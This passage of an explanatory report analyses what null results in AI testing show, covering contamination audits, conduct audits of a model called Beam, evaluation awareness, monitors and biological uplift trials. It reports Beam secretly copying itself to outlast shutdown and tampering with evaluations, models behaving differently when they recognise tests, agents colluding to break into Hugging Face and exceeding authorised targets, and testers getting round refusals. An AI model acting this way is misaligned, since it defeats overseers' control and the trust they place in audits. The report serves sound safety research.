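Errors like these distort results most when models are already good. If the best models fail 30 tasks and 18 of those are faulty, most of the apparent limit on their ability comes from the benchmark. Testers can check for this by examining the tasks that every model fails.

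Scoring rules can hide ability in the same way. In some of Reflection AI's biology tests, the instructions used a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied it into their answers, and the scoring program treated those answers as missing until the company corrected for it.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, report a larger effect. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. With a limit of 320 tokens per answer, the model scored 71%. The limit had cut off about 30% of its answers across the original questions and rewritten versions, and the model rarely used the expected answer format. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens and accepted the model's usual format, the score rose to 93%.

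The same check can show that a low score is mostly genuine. The length limit also cut off about 14% of SmolLM2-1.7B's answers. Raising the limit reduced this to 2%, but the model's score rose only from 47.5% to 48.5%.

### Planted positive controls

Researchers can make a positive control for an audit by training a model to have a hidden trait or ability. If auditors found the trait in eight of ten such models, the estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

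Opoku and Banahene built this kind of check into an audit for memorised test questions. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score well without having the ability the benchmark measures. An audit that finds no sign of memorisation is another null result.

Their audit compares a model's accuracy on the public version of each question with its accuracy on two rewritten versions that have the same answer. A model that has memorised the public wording should do better on the public version. But the rewritten versions might be harder, so the researchers also wrote questions that had never been public and measured the same gap on those. Under their strict rule, they report memorisation only if the advantage on public questions is clearly above zero both before and after they allow for the gap on the never-public questions.

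They audited five open models on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. The strict rule flagged none of the ten combinations. To see what it could have detected, they planted an advantage in the GSM8K data and simulated thousands of audits, each with 200 public questions and 60 private ones:

| Planted advantage on public questions | Detected before allowing for the ordinary gap | Detected by the strict rule |
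|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% |

The strict rule flagged at most 0.4% of audits with no planted advantage. A flag would therefore be strong evidence of a ten-point advantage, multiplying the odds of one by at least 12. A clean result is almost no evidence against such an advantage, because it multiplies the odds by about 0.95. With 800 public and 200 private questions, the rule would detect a ten-point advantage 58% of the time.

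The simpler test is much more sensitive, but it cannot distinguish memorisation from rewrites that are harder than the originals. It does put an upper limit on the advantage on public questions. For four of the ten combinations, the upper end of the interval was about five points or less.

#### Memorisation that the audit cannot see

The simulation assumed that memorisation helps only with the public wording. Opoku and Banahene tested this assumption by training four small models on 100 of the GSM8K questions, four times each. They compared the change on these questions with the change on 100 others left out of the training data.

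On average, training on a question raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewrites that were not. The audit measures only the 6-point difference, so it misses an estimated 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%). One model, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained slightly more on the rewrites, so the audit would have detected no effect even though the model had learned many of the answers.

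If the audit detects about a quarter of the effect, an upper limit of five points on the detected part means the total could be as high as about 20 points. The interval for the share it misses includes 100%, so the true limit could be much higher. However, the researchers contaminated these small models heavily, and accidental contamination may behave differently.

#### A positive control that failed

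In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make StableLM memorise ARC-Challenge questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points. The training examples had ended with a letter, as in "Answer: A", whereas the scoring method compared how likely the model was to produce the text of each option, without showing it any letters.

The researchers had decided in advance to check that the planting worked, so they drew no conclusion about the audit. They then replaced the letters with the text of the correct answers. This time, training raised accuracy on the planted questions by 49 points relative to the others. The audit still did not detect the planting (estimated advantage −2 points, interval −11 to 7), because the rewritten questions kept the answer options word for word.

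Researchers who plant a dangerous trait in a model to test an audit need a similar check. If the auditors find nothing, the researchers have to show by some other means that the model has the trait. They also have to consider whether a trait planted through concentrated training is easier to find than one that develops by accident.

### What 20 clean audits can exclude

Reflection also tested Beam's conduct, using a method that resembles a red team run by an AI model. An AI auditor gave Beam a task and an unrelated opportunity to weaken some control over itself, such as a scheduled shutdown it could disable. The auditor simulated the tools and services that Beam used, then graded the result from 1 to 10. Reflection AI counted grades of 7 or higher as clear violations. It ran 20 audits of each of 16 scenarios:

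| Behaviour | Scenarios | Audits run | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | 3 | 60 | 0% |
| Undermining oversight | 6 | 120 | 0% |
| Tampering with evaluations | 4 | 80 | about 10% |
| Continuing to run without permission | 3 | 60 | about 30% |

The formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of dangerous behaviour when audits find none. For one scenario with 20 clean audits, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Pooling the three shutdown scenarios lowers it to 4.9%, and pooling the six oversight scenarios lowers it to 2.5%.

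Those bounds are somewhat too low because Reflection discarded audits in which Beam seemed to recognise the test, the set-up was invalid, Beam never reached the decision, or there was too little evidence of what had happened. If five of a scenario's 20 audits were discarded, its bound would be 18% instead of 14%.

Reflection's chart shows bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results. When every result is zero, these intervals have zero width, just as the usual standard error is zero.

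#### Audits of the same scenario

Pooling scenarios assumes that they are reasonably alike, but Beam's results cast doubt on this. All the violations in the last row of the table came from one of the three scenarios. A rate of 30% across 60 audits is about 18 violations, so Beam must have broken the rules in nearly every audit of that scenario.

If a scenario produces a violation nearly always or almost never, auditing it again adds little information, so we could count scenarios instead of audits. Based on three clean scenarios, Beam could still resist shutdown in up to 63% of similar scenarios. Based on six, it could still undermine oversight in up to 39%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since a scenario may produce violations only some of the time, but we would learn more from auditing 20 new scenarios once each than from auditing one scenario 20 times.

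The violations provide a partial positive control, because they show that the auditor can recognise at least some serious misconduct. In the scenario that led to them, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish, and it never disclosed this. It had usually acknowledged beforehand that such a copy was not allowed.

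Reflection rated the overall risk of losing control of Beam as "Limited", partly because Beam seemed to be trying to complete its task and not to preserve itself. That distinction may help predict when Beam will behave this way again. But an unauthorised copy creates much the same problem for an operator who has shut a model down, whatever the motive.

#### Zeros that do not reflect restraint

Several other models scored zero on the same scenario. Reflection found in their transcripts that they had never considered making a copy because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their zero scores show a lack of foresight, and more capable versions of these models might notice the problem and act on it.

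When a test finds no dangerous behaviour, testers can record whether the model noticed the opportunity for it. A model that notices the opportunity and declines it provides much better evidence of good conduct than one that never notices.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make even a long clean record uninformative. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate v. If it recognises a share a of the audits, the expected rate of violations is:

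observed rate = (1 − a) × v

Twenty clean audits put the observed violation rate below 14%. If the model recognises none of the audits, v, the violation rate in real use, is also below 14%. If it recognises half, v could be as high as 28%. If it recognises 90%, the audits can't rule out any value of v, because even a model that always misbehaves in real use would produce violations in only 10% of audits.

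The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Reflection AI compared how often Beam mentioned a test in its safety evaluations and in its responses to real users' prompts from WildChat, a public collection. The rates were similar, except when prompts tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. Reflection says the comparison is a useful diagnostic, but that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

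#### Recognition without a statement

Heidari and colleagues looked for signs that six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters recognise tests without saying so. Their probe was the difference in activations between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, it distinguished WildChat prompts from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to that benchmark contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested.

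The probe may partly detect style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary messages. This is less of a problem than if the researchers had trained the probe on the benchmark itself, because its direction came from sentences about who the model was talking to. But the result doesn't show that the models had concluded they were being tested.

Heidari and colleagues also found that the probe's score barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 across all models and layers. But few answers mentioned a test, which limits how high the correlation can be (a floor effect). If a share q of answers mention a test, the highest possible rank correlation is about √(3q(1 − q)). This maximum is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (6.1% of answers) and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least often (0.17%). The low correlations are therefore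 weaker evidence than they seem that recognising a test is separate from mentioning it.

Researchers can study recognition more directly by training a model to give a visible sign when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it believes it is under evaluation. The model sometimes adds type hints even when its reasoning does not mention a test, so this model at least can recognise a test and change its behaviour without saying so.

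#### Does recognition change conduct?

Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering models towards or away from test awareness significantly affected their safety behaviour, in ways that differed between models. In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions.

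*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a forum post, reports that telling models that safety researchers would review their responses made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests and Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison.

By contrast, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, according to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

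How much this counts against the other studies depends on how small a change an experiment of this kind can detect. If a model refuses about half of a set of harmful requests and its answers are independent, researchers would need about 390 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point change, and about 4,400 for a three-point change. They would need more if some were repeated answers to the same request.

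A large experiment could still miss effects that cancel out. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, 43% when it treated the user as testing its capabilities, and 80% when it treated the user as testing its safety.

These correlations don't establish causation, because some requests may both provoke more refusals and look more like safety tests. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences of both kinds into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Compared with a neutral sentence about being tested, 10 of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the predicted direction. In the main comparison between the two kinds, compliance differed by 22 points.

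The paper is inconsistent about which kind increased compliance, so the experiment is better evidence that the two kinds had opposite effects than of the direction of each effect. The average effect across both kinds could be close to zero even though each has a substantial effect.

Removing a model's statement that it is being tested may also fail to remove the awareness behind it. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut such a sentence and let Qwen3-32B continue, the model expressed the same kind of awareness again in 66% of cases. If removal worked in only the other 34%, a true effect of 15 points would be measured as about 5.

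An experiment on a model's statements that it is being tested can't measure the effect of recognition that the model never states. In the neuron experiment described earlier, Feng and colleagues attributed at most a tenth of the fall in refusals to the loss of such statements. Knecht and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Both suggest that the statement itself often has little effect, while recognition may still affect behaviour in other ways. Reflection may therefore address only part of the problem when it discards the audits in which Beam seemed aware of the test.

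### Records of real use

After release, a developer can search records of what the model did for real users. These records cover far more interactions than any test can, and real users and tasks give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the situations weren't designed to provoke misconduct, and the developer has to detect any misconduct without knowing where to look.

Suppose a monitor searches a million conversations and finds no violations. What this excludes depends on how many conversations gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, and on the share of violations that the monitor catches:

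| Conversations with an opportunity | Share of violations caught | Upper bound on the violation rate per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 100% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% |

Even a poor monitor can put a low upper bound on the rate of misconduct that could happen in any conversation. For misconduct that requires an unusual opportunity, such as access to the model's own weights, a million conversations may provide less evidence than 20 audits.

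#### How well monitors detect misconduct

Monitors need positive controls too. Reflection AI created some by changing prompts to induce particular behaviours in Beam, then tested whether an AI monitor could identify those behaviours. The monitor scored high only if it caught the behaviour and rarely raised false alarms.

The monitor scored about 0.90 when Beam adopted an answer because an authority figure supposedly endorsed it, but it scored low when Beam changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user. If a search of real conversations using this monitor found no such changes, that would therefore be weak evidence that there were none.

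Reflection also aimed to use only prompts that really induced the behaviour. For each version of a prompt, it used 18 responses to check for an effect and another 12 to score the monitor. Using the same responses for both would have favoured prompts whose effects looked large by chance, and the monitor would have seemed to miss behaviour that the prompts had not induced.

#### Comparisons over time

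Usage records are also poor evidence about what caused a change. If the number of flagged conversations halves after a developer releases a new model, the new model may be better behaved, its misconduct may be harder to detect, or users who tried to misuse the old model may have left. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model would rule out a change in users, but the developer would still have to measure how well its monitor detects misconduct by each model.

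Some trials try to combine real use with closer observation. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models behave when they work independently, is studying Beam as it runs a vending business in Reflection's New York office. Beam chooses suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, while outside controls limit its spending. Because these controls could prevent misconduct from succeeding, the researchers also record what Beam attempts. A single business offers few independent opportunities for misconduct, but Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments into simulations that it can replay many times, which would let the researchers change one detail at a time.

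### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A model may behave well in 1,000 tests and still produce a harmful answer among billions of real requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk from tests that produced no harmful answers.

For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the harmful behaviour. A query the model refuses every time a tester tries it may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour. Sampling enough answers to measure such a small chance would take a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments they instead calculate the model's probability of writing a specific harmful sentence or keyword.

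They then look at how the probability for the riskiest queries grows as the number of queries increases. If p is the level that only one query in n exceeds, they find that for large n it approximately follows:

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from a straight-line fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test, after a change of scale. In this example, −ln p falls by a third each time n increases tenfold:

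| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer 1.7% of the time, so someone who sent that query 100 times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

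Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

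The forecasts give a developer much more information than a count of zero, but they depend heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the test and assume that real queries resemble the test queries. In these experiments, the simulated attackers did not adapt their requests to the model's answers. The overall risk calculation also treats each answer as independent, which is reasonable for unrelated users but not for AI agents that communicate with each other.

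### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A forecast based on answers to separate queries would not have covered agents working together.

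The incident also shows that a developer can be slow to detect misconduct after it happens. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI then drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Earlier tests would probably have found behaviour this common if they had created the same conditions.

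GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target in 0% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol is a positive control, but the number of runs determines how low a rate Astra's zero can rule out. The comparison could also mislead if Astra is better than Sol at recognising the test. Because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, Astra's result is weak evidence about whether the model would exceed its authority in a different situation.

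## Randomised trials of whether AI help makes people more capable

Testing a model by itself doesn't show how much it would help a person. A novice may ask the wrong questions, miss the model's mistakes, or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the two groups' success. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the AI caused it.

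Several of these trials ask whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The best-known ones found no significant difference.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 77 people had access to AI models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet only. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks used harmless materials but modelled the steps of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

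Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, but the interval does not support that conclusion if a doubling counts as substantial.

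#### The power to detect a doubling

The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Both sets of forecasts were far higher than the actual completion rates.

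If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had about a 29% chance of a significant result with its one-sided Fisher's exact test. The minimum detectable effect was a rise to about 21%, more than triple the 6.6% rate. To have 80% power to detect a doubling, the trial would have needed about 280 people per group.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. They put its power at 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which is slightly less than a doubling of the rate. That seems high, as Fisher's exact test gives about 24%.

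The lack of statistical significance alone multiplies the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by about 0.73. The factor falls to about 0.36 if we also take into account that the AI group did slightly worse. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should now give a doubling a probability of about 27%.

### Why the graded outcomes looked more positive

With so few people finishing in either group, the main outcome was close to its floor. It also treated someone who nearly finished the same as someone who never started. Other outcomes recorded more of this progress:

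| Outcome | Result | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Yes, as the main outcome |
| Cell culture task | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without (p = 0.059) | Yes, as a secondary outcome |
| Time to complete cell culture | About six days less with AI (p = 0.02) | Yes, as an exploratory outcome |
| Success on a typical task, pooling all five tasks | 1.42 times as high with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) | No |

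Success rates on the cell culture task were well above the floor, so it had a better chance of showing a benefit. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +29 percentage points. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). However, attendance came after random assignment, so having AI might have affected who kept attending. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes.

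Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones. For each task, the researchers' statistical model estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI users tended to get further. A probability of 81% is weak evidence, roughly comparable to a one-sided p-value of 0.19.

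#### The estimate of 1.4 times

The estimate of 1.42 comes from a post-hoc analysis, meaning one that researchers choose after seeing the results. It uses Bayesian models to combine results from the five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. The chosen model gives an 85.5% probability that AI would increase success on a typical task of this kind. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

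A post-hoc analysis generally deserves less weight than a planned one, because researchers can keep trying methods until they find an effect. This one partly guards against that problem because it includes every task, and the alternative models gave similar pooled estimates. Still, five tasks are very few for predicting what would happen on a new one, and the interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and a large increase.

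The main outcome provides very little evidence about modest effects, so it doesn't conflict with the graded outcomes. Together, the results make it more likely than not that AI gave novices a modest benefit on individual tasks, but its effect on finishing the whole sequence remains very uncertain. Reading only one set of results could lead someone to conclude that AI was useless to novices (from the main outcome) or that it clearly helped them (from the graded outcomes).

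#### Heavy users and light users

Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success. But the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong relationship remains possible. The researchers also didn't randomise how much people used the models. If people who were struggling asked for more help, that could hide a real benefit.

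### The 2024 trials by OpenAI and RAND

Two earlier studies looked at planning and information-gathering instead of laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), individuals answered questions about stages of developing a biological threat.

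| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main comparison | 12 teams of three | 50 biology experts and 50 students |
| Time allowed | Seven weeks | Five hours |
| Main measure | Viability of the plan, from 1 to 9 | Accuracy of the answers, from 1 to 10 |
| Difference with AI | −0.22 points | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students |
| Researchers' conclusion | Attack planning was beyond the models' capabilities | GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" |

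#### RAND's twelve teams

In RAND's study, four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. The difference in scores was −0.22 points (p = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published scores, runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. But that is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, so if AI had really changed the score by one point, the study would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. For 80% power, the true change would have to be about 1.4 points. They also say that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but even with that many teams, the chance of detecting it would be about one in three.

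The conclusion that attack planning was beyond the models' capabilities is therefore too strong if it depends only on this comparison. Mouton and colleagues also relied on the chat logs, which they say showed no meaningful assistance, and on the lack of any plan with a satisfactory score. The low scores show that the teams didn't produce a viable plan, but they don't rule out that AI affected how close the teams came. The researchers write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

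One of the models refused many detailed questions, so the study partly tested its safeguards. RAND later added a team skilled at getting round safeguards, which scored highest, at 5.24. But this team was not part of the randomised comparison, its plan did not go through the full scoring process, and it appears from the logs to have succeeded mainly by reading the academic literature. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Differences between teams also make an effect of AI harder to detect, particularly with only 12 teams.

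#### The argument over OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI tested five outcomes on five tasks, separately for experts and students. It found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. However, it said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate. He wrote that it makes sense for a search through many unrelated measures, but that this study had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that each group had only 25 people.

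The correction could have greatly reduced the trial's power. Suppose AI improved scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. With 25 people per group and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the power would be nearly 80%. If the correction covered all 50 combinations of outcome, task and type of participant, the threshold would fall to 0.001 and the power to less than 25%.

Marcus is right that a single planned test of total accuracy would not need this correction. But choosing that test after seeing 50 results would also make a false positive more likely, so it matters whether the researchers planned it. He suggested a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would avoid both problems.

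He overstated the evidence in some of his other arguments. He noted that experts with AI did better on all five tasks, and compared this to the 1 in 32 chance of five coins all landing heads. But the same experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. He also noted that experts with AI were four times as likely to reach a high score on one task. That was four people out of 25 against one out of 25, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17.

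OpenAI had already acknowledged some of these concerns in its report. It said that the study could detect only very large effects, that standard methods aim to avoid false positives, and that false negatives may be much more harmful when the purpose is to warn of danger. It interpreted the results as showing that GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. This is more cautious than concluding "no effect", but the phrase "at most a mild uplift" still implies an upper limit that the study didn't establish.

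The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. As Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a participant who missed an early step in OpenAI's trial got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. For both studies, Walsh recommended looking at which steps people failed and why.

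### A positive control for an uplift trial

Drug regulators have a similar problem when a trial finds no difference between treatments. The FDA guideline on assay sensitivity mentioned in the first section is the American edition of *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), which ICH, an international body, wrote for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States.

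If a new drug does no better than a placebo, the drug may be ineffective, or the trial may have lacked assay sensitivity, meaning it couldn't have detected any drug's effect, perhaps because patients didn't take their pills. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by adding a third group that receives a drug already known to work. If that drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the result is evidence that the new drug is ineffective. If neither beats the placebo, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works.

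An uplift trial could add a group with a human helper. For instance, Hong and colleagues could have given a third group the internet and an experienced laboratory technician who answered questions by text. The possible results would have quite different meanings:

| Internet only | Internet and AI | Internet and technician | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 30% | The trial can detect good help, and the AI provided much less of it |
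| 6% | 6% | 6% | The trial has not shown that any help of this kind would make a difference |
| 6% | 30% | 30% | Both kinds of help work |

Restricting the technician to text would make the comparison fairer, because a demonstration at the bench could teach things the AI could not. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique matters. Adding a fourth group with in-person help could show how much it matters.

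If a technician's help raised completion from 6% to 30%, that would show only that the trial can detect a very large benefit. To test whether it could detect a modest one, researchers would also need a weaker positive control, such as a good written protocol, and enough participants to detect that control's effect. They could try both controls in a pilot, which might also reveal that hardly anyone finishes the tasks. Hong and colleagues ran a pilot, but the tasks still proved much harder than they expected.

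*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, also reports that its chosen protocol had low resolving power. It argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead measure success at many points and describe how people use the AI. Those measurements would help to avoid a floor effect and explain failures. But a regulator who needs to know whether AI could double the success rate still needs a comparison large enough to detect that.

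### Newer models and more skilled users

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so neither had much time to affect the results. No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that PhD-level biologists scored significantly higher on written protocols with AI than with the internet alone (0.64 against 0.37), although none of their plans was fully viable. Like the 2024 trials, this measured written planning rather than laboratory performance.

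How long a null result remains relevant depends on why people failed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task. A more accurate model could correct those errors, but it might do much less for someone who can't keep cells free of contamination. If researchers record where each participant got stuck, they can judge which failures a newer model would probably prevent.

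Results for novices may not apply to skilled users. An expert can notice a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, which fits this explanation. However, the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. The difference could therefore come from the model instead of the users' skill, or from chance, since each group had only 25 people.

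An average can also hide a benefit to a few people. If one person in 50 could complete the core sequence with AI but not without it, Hong and colleagues' AI group would have gained only one or two completions. Their trial could not have detected an effect that small, but the effect could matter a great deal if millions of people had access to the model.
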